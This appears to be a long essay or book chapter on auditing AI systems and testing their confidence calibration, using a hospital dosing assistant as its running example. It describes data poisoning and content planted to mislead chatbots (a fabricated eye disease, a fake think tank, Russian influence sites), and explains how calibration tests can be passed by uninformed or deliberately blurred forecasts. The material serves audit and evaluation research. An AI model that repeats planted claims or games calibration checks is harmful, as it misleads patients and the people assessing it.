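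The argument for white-box access is mostly about the model's internals. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is usually far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities the developer tried to remove return.

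Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. An auditor with black-box access can only collect cases in which the model treats liberal and conservative users alike. An auditor with white-box access can also test whether the model's internal activity reveals a user's politics. If it doesn't, the auditor has stronger evidence than those cases provide that the model will treat both groups alike.

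But the hospital couldn't use any of these techniques to find out which guideline is out of date. The case for auditing the evidence rests on outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data and documentation. Casper and colleagues cite inspections of widely used training sets in which researchers found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to the data also helps auditors investigate data poisoning. Documentation can show where the developer took shortcuts and how it responded to faults found in its own tests.

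This review supports its two conclusions unevenly. It cites many studies in which access to a model's internals exposed failures. Its evidence on data shows that inspectors find bad material, but not how much that material changes a model's answers, let alone its confidence. A more direct test would have two teams audit the same system, one with the data and one without.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit. Asking a system repeated questions shows how it would behave in practice, and the method works whatever the system's internal design. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. They also guard against different mistakes. One such mistake is to trust the hospital's documentation, which may describe the library that staff meant to install while the assistant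 is searching last year's copy.

Seeing the evidence is most clearly useful after a failure. A wrong dose looks the same whichever part of the pipeline caused it, so the score alone doesn't show what to repair. Casper and colleagues say the main way to fix a problem found by black-box testing is to train the system on the examples it got wrong, which can leave the underlying problem in place. For instance, training the assistant to give the right cefepime dose wouldn't correct the other doses in an old guideline.

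The pharmacists also need to know which patients the error reached. If the assistant logs the pages it retrieves, they can list every answer since March that drew on the old guideline. If there were 40 such answers, checking a random tenth of all answers would have turned up about four. The pharmacists could estimate the total from that sample, but they couldn't identify the other 36 patients. There is no such log for training data, and a later section covers methods for tracing its influence.

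Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer make a broader version of this argument from computer security in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025), an essay on Schneier's security site. They expect integrity to matter more for AI systems than the field's other two traditional aims, confidentiality and availability. Data can go wrong before training, during training, while the system is running or when its output passes to another system, and the results may still look valid. They therefore want checks at every layer. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test at the end, but it is an argument from security practice, and the failures they list, such as biased hiring systems and fatal decisions by autonomous vehicles, are bad outcomes that scoring could in principle detect.

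### Answers that are hard to mark

Some important questions have no reference answer. A doctor may ask which of two drugs would work better for a particular patient, but no one will ever know how the patient would have done on the drug not chosen. Williams says that what counts as correct in legal work often depends on the jurisdiction, existing doctrine and the client's strategy. If a tool reports 80% confidence that a legal argument is sound, there may be no agreed outcome to score that confidence against. An assessor can still check whether the argument relies on real cases and current law.

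Even when an answer is clearly wrong, the marker may not notice. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing case that the court is bound to follow. A lawyer can look up the invented citation, but nothing in the text points to the missing case, so finding it means doing the research again. Access to the evidence can help, because a search log would show whether the case was in the tool's library and whether the search returned it.

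Williams also argues, citing Casper and colleagues, that tests of outputs overstate reliability. They can confirm only the failures that are visible in the output, so the failure rate they measure is a lower bound on the true one. A short calculation shows when this holds. Let f be the true share of bad answers, d the share of those that the marker catches, and a the share of good answers that the marker wrongly rejects. The measured failure rate is

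m = fd + (1 − f)a

If the marker never rejects a good answer, the measured failure rate can't be higher than the true rate. For example, if 10% of answers are failures and the marker catches 60% of those failures, the measured rate is 6%. A system that always states 94% confidence would then look perfectly calibrated, although it is right only 90% of the time.

But if the same marker also rejects 5% of good answers, the measured rate is 10.5%, above the true rate. Williams describes a study of software for checking legal citations in which the most sensitive system caught 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Counting every flag as an error would give at least 1.66 times the real number of errors. The lower-bound claim is therefore safest for omissions marked by careful people, and doesn't hold for all output testing.

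Williams also describes a legal task for which scoring works well, picking out the documents relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted software for this task for more than a decade. The set of documents is fixed, people can mark a sample at reasonable cost, and the accepted standard is an error rate. Dose questions are more like this task than like drafting a legal brief, so the lack of reference answers is a weaker argument for auditing the hospital assistant than for auditing a legal one.

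### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called "bixonimania" to show students how false information gets into language models. Blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

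The team made the fraud obvious to anyone who read the preprints. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The disease's name ends in "-mania", a suffix used in psychiatry, not eye medicine. One paper stated that it and its 50 participants were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the team had consulted physicians and patients to limit any harm. She had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of the models.

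By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, but the timing suggests that the chatbots found the early material through web search. The first blog post appeared in March 2024, and the second preprint didn't appear until May. A few weeks is very little time for new text to enter a commercial model through training. Outsiders can't tell from the answers which route the material took, but the fix depends on it. Removing a claim from a trained model is much harder than dropping a page from a search index,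 which a search company can do in a day.

The invented disease then entered the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in India. Their paper in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the fake preprints. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look more credible to the models.

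The editor-in-chief of Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026 because it contained three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the staff no longer had confidence in the work's "accuracy or provenance". Banchhor and colleagues disagreed with the decision. Nature reported on the affair in April 2026, and the preprint server has since taken down both papers.

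By March 2026, chatbots had become more cautious about bixonimania, but not consistently. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT said that month that the condition was probably made up, then a few days later presented it as a proposed new subtype of a real condition. Copilot said the diagnosis wasn't widely recognised but cited articles and case reports as evidence for it.

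### Whether marking the answers would have exposed it

An eye specialist who saw Copilot's description would have marked it wrong. But an assessor could only get that description from a direct question by asking about bixonimania by name, and had little reason to do so before the hoax became public.

A test based on symptoms would probably have missed the error. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned a lot of screen time. A benchmark that marks the first diagnosis would have given them full credit. Long simulated consultations could have exposed the error, but they take more work to run and mark.

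The assessor's reference answers could also have been wrong, because after November 2024 a search of the medical literature would have found a peer-reviewed paper that treated the disease as real. By March 2026 ChatGPT's answer also varied from day to day. An assessor who asked only once might have seen only the sceptical answer, so the question would have had to be repeated.

Reading the evidence would have exposed the hoax immediately, but only if someone had opened the right document. The Cureus paper shows that people may even cite a document without reading it carefully. An audit needs a way to select suspicious documents, and a chatbot's strange answer is one of the best clues. Judging the answers and auditing the evidence would have worked better together here. A doctor who noticed an unfamiliar disease could have followed the citation and read that the study was invented.

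The episode is limited evidence about calibration. The published quotations include neither confidence figures nor the share of answers that were wrong, so they don't show whether the chatbots' stated probabilities were too high. Some models also tend to accept false premises, so a chatbot might agree that an invented disease exists even if nobody has planted anything about it. Asking about an invented disease name that has never been published would help separate this tendency from the effect of the preprints. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence of the planted material's influence than mere agreement would be, because it repeated the specific cause given in that material.

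### Planted content outside experiments

People also plant material for chatbots without announcing that it is fake. In August 2026 Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* described the website of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looked like a research body on Israel and Palestine. The site had published at least 100 articles in just over a week, none with a named author. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, it produced more than half a million words in nine days. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* examined US foreign-agent filings, which included $1 million in invoices from an advertising agency working for Israel.

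This is strong evidence that someone tried to influence chatbots, but not that they succeeded. The same is true of the evidence for an earlier campaign. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reported in April that Israel had paid a former Trump adviser's firm $9 million for work that included making AI systems more likely to retrieve favourable information. The firm also sent text messages and ran digital advertising, so the payment covered more than the work on chatbots.

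Other reports do show planted material reaching users. Lawfare recounts a July 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading models repeated stories linked to a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. Some of the stories came from sites posing as local American newspapers. The figure applies only to models from 2024 and to questions about those stories. Gizmodo covered a report by the security company Aurascape, which found that scammers had got their own phone numbers into AI answers to people looking for customer support.

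The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Most of the models it asked about an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window said the picture was real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others continued to give wrong ones. Not all of the false material was planted to mislead chatbots, and the count of 39 doesn't show how often they make such errors.

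Planting happens and sometimes works, but these reports don't establish how often it corrupts ordinary answers. They support both checking answers and auditing sources. NewsGuard and Full Fact caught errors by checking answers because they already knew which claims were false. Reporters found the Hanover Institute by examining the source and its funding, without having to wait for a chatbot to repeat its claims.

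### Authentic documents with false contents

An obvious objection to auditing is that a perfect record of where a document came from, and proof that nobody has altered it, would not show that its contents are correct. In the Cureus paper, for example, the authors worked at a real hospital and reported on real patients, and the published text was the one they had submitted, but the sentence about bixonimania was still false.

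Trust in a source can even make false claims more convincing. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes a Cambridge Festival event where four speakers presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two liars received the fewest votes. One was an actor, and the other, Joyce, was a real researcher who presented her own project with falsified results. Her personal connection to the work helped convince the audience. One of the honest speakers lost credibility partly because she hadn't personally contributed to the work she presented.

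The objection defeats any audit that checks only signatures and dates. Schneier and Ottenheimer define integrity more broadly, to include whether data was accurate and complete when it was collected. An auditor who adopts this definition must also check the contents, and so needs a reference answer, which may mean asking a specialist, repeating a measurement or comparing independent sources. Auditors therefore face the same difficulty as assessors who mark answers, though one check of a guideline may cover hundreds of answers based on it.

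Provenance is useful even when it doesn't establish truth. Checking the fake preprints' authors would have shown that their university didn't exist. When an authentic paper is retracted, a record of citations lets a hospital find everything that relied on it.

Whether sources are independent also affects how confident a system should be. Suppose a claim initially has an even chance of being true, and two sources that are each right nine times in ten both support it. If their errors are independent, the odds are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the second source copied the first, it adds nothing and the probability is still 90%. The Cureus paper's sentence about bixonimania cited a fake preprint, so a system that counted the two as independent evidence would have been too confident.

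## A middle position: test the answers while changing the evidence

The hospital's pharmacists could find out how much the assistant depends on its kidney guideline by deleting it from a test copy of the library and asking the same dose questions again. They would still mark only the answers, but they would control the evidence behind them. This needs more access than output-only assessment, since the tester must be able to change the evidence available to the system, but nobody has to read the whole library or trace the cause of each answer.

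Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that marking a single run can't replace a test that changes the evidence. Any answer, with the full record of the steps that led to it, could have come from either of two systems that behave identically on the original evidence, even though only one of them would change its answer if the evidence changed. An assessor who has only the original run must give both the same mark.

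The proof is almost trivial, but the problem occurs in practice. Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data, then asked an AI agent which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The right answer was PECAM1. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

Asking a model where its answer came from isn't enough either. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), models that had taken an answer from a document still attributed it to that document after the experimenters had deleted or replaced the text. The attribution correctly identifies the original source, but a pharmacist couldn't use it to tell whether the current library supports the dose.

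### Evidence-state calibration

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, turned the idea into a definition. For an evidence state x, let p(x) be the probability that the system answers correctly from that state, and c(x) its confidence, computed before it answers. Evidence-state calibration requires two things:

1. **Calibration.** Among all states with confidence c, the average success probability is c.
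2. **Evidence sensitivity.** For any two states s and t of the same question, c(t) − c(s) ≈ p(t) − p(s).

Whether an answer is correct depends on what the model already knows as well as on the documents. A model that learned the dose in training may still answer correctly when the guideline is missing, and in that case its confidence should stay high.

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose the assistant gets a dose question right 90% of the time with the guideline and 30% of the time without it, and the two states are equally common in the test:

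| Confidence with guideline | Confidence without | Calibrated | Moves with success | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | No | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | No | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The constant 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers are right overall. But it doesn't change with the evidence, so it is 0.3 too low in one state and 0.3 too high in the other. Its mean squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. The miscalibrated confidence in the second row is much closer to the truth.

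Li and colleagues split this error into two parts. For question i with mᵢ states, write c̄ᵢ and p̄ᵢ for its average confidence and average success, and let δₛₜ = [c(t) − c(s)] − [p(t) − p(s)] be the gap between the two changes. Then, weighting each question by its number of states,

mean (c − p)² = meanᵢ (c̄ᵢ − p̄ᵢ)² + meanᵢ [(1/2mᵢ²) Σₛₜ δₛₜ²]

To derive this, we define the error in a state as c − p. For each question, the average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. That variance is half the average squared difference between the errors over all ordered pairs of states, and the difference between the errors in two states is δ.

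For the constant 0.6, the first term is zero. The gap δ is 0.6 in one direction and −0.6 in the other, so the second term is (0.36 + 0.36)/8 = 0.09. Ordinary calibration does not constrain this term because it depends only on the average success of all states that share a confidence value, and here both states have confidence 0.6. For any constant confidence, the second term equals the variance of success among the question's states.

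The Brier score does show the fault if the assistant is tested both with and without the guideline. It is 0.24 for the constant confidence and 0.15 for the matching one, and the difference of 0.09 is the resolution that the constant confidence lacks. If the pharmacists had tested the assistant only with the guideline, a constant confidence of 0.9 would have scored as well as the matching one, but it would have been 60 percentage points too high without the guideline.

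### Confidence when evidence is missing

Agreement between repeated answers, which worked fairly well in the audit of Apple's model, can fail badly when evidence disappears. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini questions about a paragraph while gradually removing its text, and collected ten answers per question at each length. On the 148 of 400 questions whose answers depended heavily on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5% as the text disappeared, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the samples on average. Van Buuren chose these 148 partly because their accuracy fell, so some of the drop reflects that selection.

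On another 41 questions, the model gave almost the same wrong answer every time without the paragraph. For example, when asked only what "AFC" stands for, it answered the Asian Football Confederation, but the missing paragraph was about the American Football Conference. Overall, entropy tracked accuracy somewhat better than agreement did. When half the text remained, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and agreement explained 19%. But entropy can't reveal the errors on those 41 questions, because repeating one wrong answer gives an entropy of zero.

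In an earlier study, *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added evidence instead of removing it. They gave models one hint at a time about an unnamed city and checked whether confidence matched accuracy at each stage and rose as hints accumulated. They also replaced some hints with empty exchanges to test whether confidence rises just because a conversation gets longer. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence showed practically no tendency to rise with the hints (rank correlation −0.07). The probability it gave that the hints were sufficient to single out its answer did rise (rank correlation 0.69), but differed from accuracy by 35 points on average.

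### How SuffiCE works

Li and colleagues trained models to meet both conditions with a method called SuffiCE, short for Sufficiency Confidence Estimation. It has three steps:

1. Build several evidence states for each question by showing different parts of the evidence.
2. Have a fixed copy of the model answer ten times from each state, and record the share of correct answers.
3. Ask another copy whether the information is sufficient, with "A" for answer now and "S" for seek more. Its confidence is the probability of A as a share of the two. Train this copy until that probability matches the recorded share.

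The third step uses a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving the true success probability. The estimator needs reference answers only during training.

Li and colleagues used three sets of questions. MIMIC consisted of 200 real emergency admissions for one of four abdominal diseases, and MedQA of 209 cases based on US medical licensing questions. In both, the model always saw the patient's history, and sometimes also the results of the physical examination, scans or other tests. Questions in the third set, MuSiQue, require facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs. When Li and colleagues withheld any of these, they substituted irrelevant paragraphs so that the number of paragraphs wouldn't reveal how much evidence was missing.

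The results for Kimi K2.6, one of four models tested, were:

| Questions | Brier, untrained | Brier, rescaled | Brier, SuffiCE | Change correlation, untrained | Change correlation, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| MedQA | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| MuSiQue | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

These Brier scores compare confidence with the share of ten answers that were correct, so they are lower than scores based on single answers. The change correlation measures whether confidence rises most when added evidence raises success most. Across all four models, SuffiCE cut the Brier score by 20–60% from the untrained level and raised AUROC by up to 0.16.

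For Kimi, rescaling the untrained confidence alone gave more than 80% of the improvement in the Brier score. The change correlation is a better sign that the model learned to respond to its evidence, but even after training it was only a moderate 0.47 on the medical questions, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how success changed.

On MuSiQue questions where each fact leads to the next, a model given the first two paragraphs but not the third answered correctly only 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence in these cases from 0.71 to 0.16, which is closer to its accuracy.

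In a MedQA case, a two-day-old boy had Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy can confirm. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, diagnosed it in two of ten attempts from the history alone and in four of ten with an X-ray added. Before training, its confidence was at least 0.96 with or without the X-ray. After training, its confidence was about 0.5 in both cases and rose to 0.97 with the biopsy, when all ten answers were right. The trained model's confidence therefore reflected the decisive test but was still too high without it.

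A hospital couldn't simply install an estimator trained elsewhere. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA and tested it on MIMIC, it ranked cases better than before training, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. It had learned which evidence matters, but its estimates still reflected the success rate on MedQA.

Another of their results is more encouraging for an outside assessor. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Kimi's success rates predicted them at least as well as Kimi did, by Brier score, on all three datasets. An assessor who can choose the evidence and mark the answers might therefore be able to build a useful confidence estimator without access to the tested model's weights.

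### Known-good and known-bad samples

Laboratories check an instrument by measuring samples whose composition they already know. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes checking AI systems the same way, with a verified case and a copy that contains one deliberate error. The tester first makes a neutral request to evaluate the case, then says a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what, and finally asks for a line-by-line check.

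Lavinda tried this on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, with a correct report of a chemistry experiment and five altered versions. The model caught three of the five errors at first and all five after the teaching assistant's supposed objection. One error it first missed was a volume of 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. The model had built a consistent calculation around the wrong volume and reported a yield of 51.2%. It kept that figure even after noticing the unit error, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. Finding an error and correcting the answer should therefore be scored separately.

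The correct report is a necessary control because a system that doubted everything would catch every planted error. ChatGPT accepted this report at first. After the objection, it raised some speculative doubts but kept the correct yield.

Each version was run only once, and Lavinda uses "calibration" to mean checking an instrument, without asking for probabilities. But the design could easily be adapted to test confidence. The pharmacists could give the assistant today's creatinine value in one run and yesterday's, still labelled with its date, in another. If the assistant is less likely to get the dose right with the older value, its confidence should be lower in that run.

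Changes that leave the information the same are also useful controls. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), rewording a scenario without changing its information left the estimated probabilities within a preset margin at least 93.8% of the time. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the possible states lowered that figure to as little as 70.8%. A tester who changed both the content and the position of the evidence could mistake the effect of one change for that of the other.

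### Tracing success to a supplied value

A correct answer may also come from information that the tester never meant the system to have, such as a published answer key found during a web search. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, call the source of a success its provenance and test for it by running each question three times. The agent first has only the permitted evidence. In the second run, an extra source contains the correct answer, and in the third the same source contains a wrong answer of similar type and length. On 135 questions based on Wikipedia, each asked through four interfaces, accuracy was:

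| Model | Permitted evidence only | Correct value added | Wrong value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The first two runs alone can't show whether any extra source would help, perhaps by prompting the agent to search differently. The third run, which added a matched wrong value, rules this out as the whole explanation. Accuracy was 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct value than with the wrong one, a difference that combines the help from the correct value with the harm from the wrong one. Adding the wrong value lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points compared with adding no source.

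The leak also distorted the comparison between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points on permitted evidence but trailed it by 0.6 points when the correct value was available, a difference too small to show a real reversal.

Luo and Peng then split the answer between two sources, neither of which was sufficient alone. The correct value still scored higher than the wrong one, by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. They also tried a simple inspection method that searches the log for a single source containing the words of both the question and the answer. When one source contained the whole answer, this method separated leaked successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of at least 0.92. After the split, the AUROC was 0.38 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen. Changing the evidence revealed a dependence that searching individual sources missed, though a search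 designed for pairs of sources might have found it.

### Whether the answer should follow the evidence

These designs set different standards for how a good system should respond to altered evidence. Zhang and Li tested agents on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, with the relevant data intact, withdrawn or edited to support a different answer. The Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data intact and 83% of the time without it. In only 41% of runs did the agent answer correctly with the data intact, react when it was withdrawn and follow it when it was edited. Mean stated confidence was 90 with the data intact, 69 after it was withdrawn and 77 after it was edited.

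Zhang and Li treat following the reversed data as the correct response, which makes sense if the aim is to test data analysis. But if someone multiplied a dose in the hospital's library by ten, the pharmacists would want the assistant to reject the page. Zhang and Li concede that a scientist might distrust data that contradict known biology, but in most runs where the model kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

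Evidence-state calibration avoids this dispute because it compares the assistant's confidence with how often its answers match a reference answer, whatever the library contains. The assistant may rely on its training when a page is wrong, as long as its confidence matches how often doing so gives the right answer.

### Untested faults and training data

The tester has to guess which faults to try. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers only the evidence states in the training set, and every state they built withheld evidence rather than falsifying it. A later section covers experiments with deliberately false evidence.

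Trying every possible gap isn't feasible either. The cardiology library described earlier held 123 documents, so removing each one in turn would mean repeating the whole test 123 times, and there are about 10³⁷ possible combinations of documents to remove. A tester can concentrate on the documents that matter most, but has to know something about the library to choose them.

Altering evidence convincingly also takes work. Zhang and Li built and checked each version by hand. Only 22 of the 193 questions in their main source had answers that could be confirmed from the data with a simple statistic. During development, one agent noticed an edit because of a file name left inside a compressed file.

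Even a thorough test shows only how the system responds to each version of the evidence. If the pharmacists learn that an outdated guideline ruins the assistant's calibration, somebody still has to check whether the live library contains one.

Training data are even harder to test this way. A tester can withhold a guideline in seconds, but removing an article's influence from an ordinary model generally means retraining it. Luo and Peng change only what an agent sees during the test and don't try to infer what was in its training data. Without documents, an agent could answer correctly from general knowledge or a memorised test question, or wrongly because of planted text or simple ignorance.

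Testers can sometimes make what a model learned in training unusable without removing it. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten tasks, accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This suggests that knowledge from training had been competing with the data, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge was sound.

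*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a partial exception, a language model with separate modules for different datasets. Removing the news module requires no retraining and lowers the model's performance on news writing, so a tester could compare answers with and without that dataset. The method works only if the developer designed the model this way, and it removes a whole dataset at once, so it couldn't isolate the effect of one false article.

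## What a good calibration score cannot show

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test. Statisticians and economists found this while studying whether good calibration is evidence of knowledge, a question they have examined since the early 1980s, usually with a weather forecaster in place of an AI system. So if the assistant's 90% answers are right 90% of the time, the pharmacists can't conclude from that alone that it knows something about drug doses. Even in a well-informed system, a fault that affects only a few answers barely changes the score, and may not change it at all if the reference answers contain the same fault.

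### Why an informed forecaster passes

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) gave the basic argument for using calibration as a test. Each day a forecaster states the chance of rain tomorrow given everything known so far, and these probabilities obey the laws of probability. A tester selects some of the days by any rule that doesn't depend on the outcome being forecast, such as picking every day with a forecast near 30% or every day that follows rain. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days will shrink to zero as the selected days accumulate. If the forecaster's probabilities are the true ones, the gap will shrink to zero.

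The forecaster in this theorem learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without such feedback, a forecaster should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if the events seem independent. An AI system that answers a fixed list of questions usually gets no feedback between them, and its errors are often related. Suppose the assistant has good reason to be 90% sure that a guideline is current, and 100 of its answers depend entirely on that guideline. Those answers will be either all correct or all wrong, so the pharmacists will measure an accuracy of 100% or 0%, even though 90% was a sensible confidence.

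### Passing without knowledge

Dawid also noted that a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, just as the constant assistant was. Language models don't always score as well as this uninformative rule. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several on 300 questions from prediction markets, where the base rate was 40%. Stating 40% every time would have given an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. The models, which newer ones have since replaced, had ECEs from 0.120 to 0.395, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than the constant forecast, by about 6%.

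A forecaster who always gives the same probability must know the long-run frequency in advance to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster without this or any other advance knowledge can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

The randomness is essential. Oakes (1985) showed that every fixed forecasting rule fails for some pattern of weather. An opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It would then always rain on the 30% days and never on the 70% days, so every forecast would be at least 50 points out. In the usual version of the problem, described in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw,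 and so can't tell which side of 50% the next forecast will fall on.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker":

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. Each day the forecaster could work out the probability of rain and announce it, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values.
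2. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N). Over T days, chance adds an expected error of at most ½√(N/T), which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³. The expected calibration error is then at most 1/N.
3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies. Because the game is finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

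The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker. A thousand days are enough to keep the expected error to at most 0.1. The proof shows only that the strategy exists, but other researchers have since given explicit procedures. Hart recalls that several journals turned down Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

### Harder tests of the same kind

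In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) review a series of proofs that checking calibration on many subsets of days, much as multicalibration does for groups of patients, doesn't expose an uninformed forecaster. They call a test manipulable if someone who knows nothing about the process behind the data can choose forecasts at random and be very likely to pass, whatever the data turn out to be.

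The most general results cover any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes that followed. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if such a test is likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, a strategic forecaster who knows nothing about them can be likely to pass it too. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) reports that this remains true even if the tester has an infinite record. For finite records, the proof again uses a minimax theorem. Whatever process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who knew it would be likely to pass by reporting the true probabilities, so the theorem implies that some random strategy is nearly as likely to pass against every process.

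These proofs apply only to tests that an honest expert would pass whatever the truth turns out to be. A rule that requires a Brier score below 0.2 is not such a test, because an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses would score 0.25 and fail. That rule is fair only if the tester already knows that the questions are more predictable than coin tosses. The pharmacists know this about most drug doses, so they can reasonably demand resolution as well as calibration.

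Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities may pass without revealing them. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study experts who profit from influencing their listeners, such as a financial analyst on commission. In their example each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. They give ten days of forecasts from three forecasters, which produce these scores:

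| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Passes at a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (truthful) | 0.00 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 60% and 40% (blurred) | 0.00 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 100% and 0% (exaggerated) | 0.20 | 0.20 | No |

The blurred forecasts pass the calibration test because each figure covers a mixture of likely and unlikely days. The exaggerated forecasts have a better Brier score but fail the test. Jain and Perchet prove that a calibrated expert can merge true probabilities in this way but cannot push them further apart. They apply this to a financial platform whose users spend less time on it when its forecasts are precise, and find that the platform may do best by blurring them. A company selling a medical assistant could have a similar motive to blur its forecasts.

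### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can fail

One remedy, used in Olszewski and Sandroni's own test, is to require the forecaster to hand over a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts it would give after events that never happen. The true theory passes with probability 1, and every way of choosing a theory at random fails on some sequences of outcomes. However, Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they stop short of recommending the test.

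This approach suits AI systems better than human experts, because an assessor can ask the assistant about patients who don't exist. Testing the assistant with different versions of the evidence is a similar approach, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Testers can also use what they already know about the world. If every day has the same unknown chance of rain, a tester can require one fixed forecast on the first day and compare it with the long-run frequency of rain. A forecaster who doesn't know that frequency can't be sure of passing. Sandroni and Shmaya make a weaker assumption, that the order of rainy and dry days carries no information. They construct a test that an uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing, but it requires an infinite record, and an uninformed forecaster can still pass when the record is finite, however long it is.

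Comparing two forecasters is easier than certifying one. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the products are f and g, the first forecaster's score is f/(f + g). In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and the first forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain while the second always gives 10%. After one wet day and one dry day, f = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and g = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the score is 0.73. After ten of each, it is above 0.9999. The test quickly identifies the better forecaster, but both are wrong about the chance of rain, which is 50%. The test also can't distinguish between two assistants that search the same corrupted library and state the same confidence, because their score stays at 0.5.

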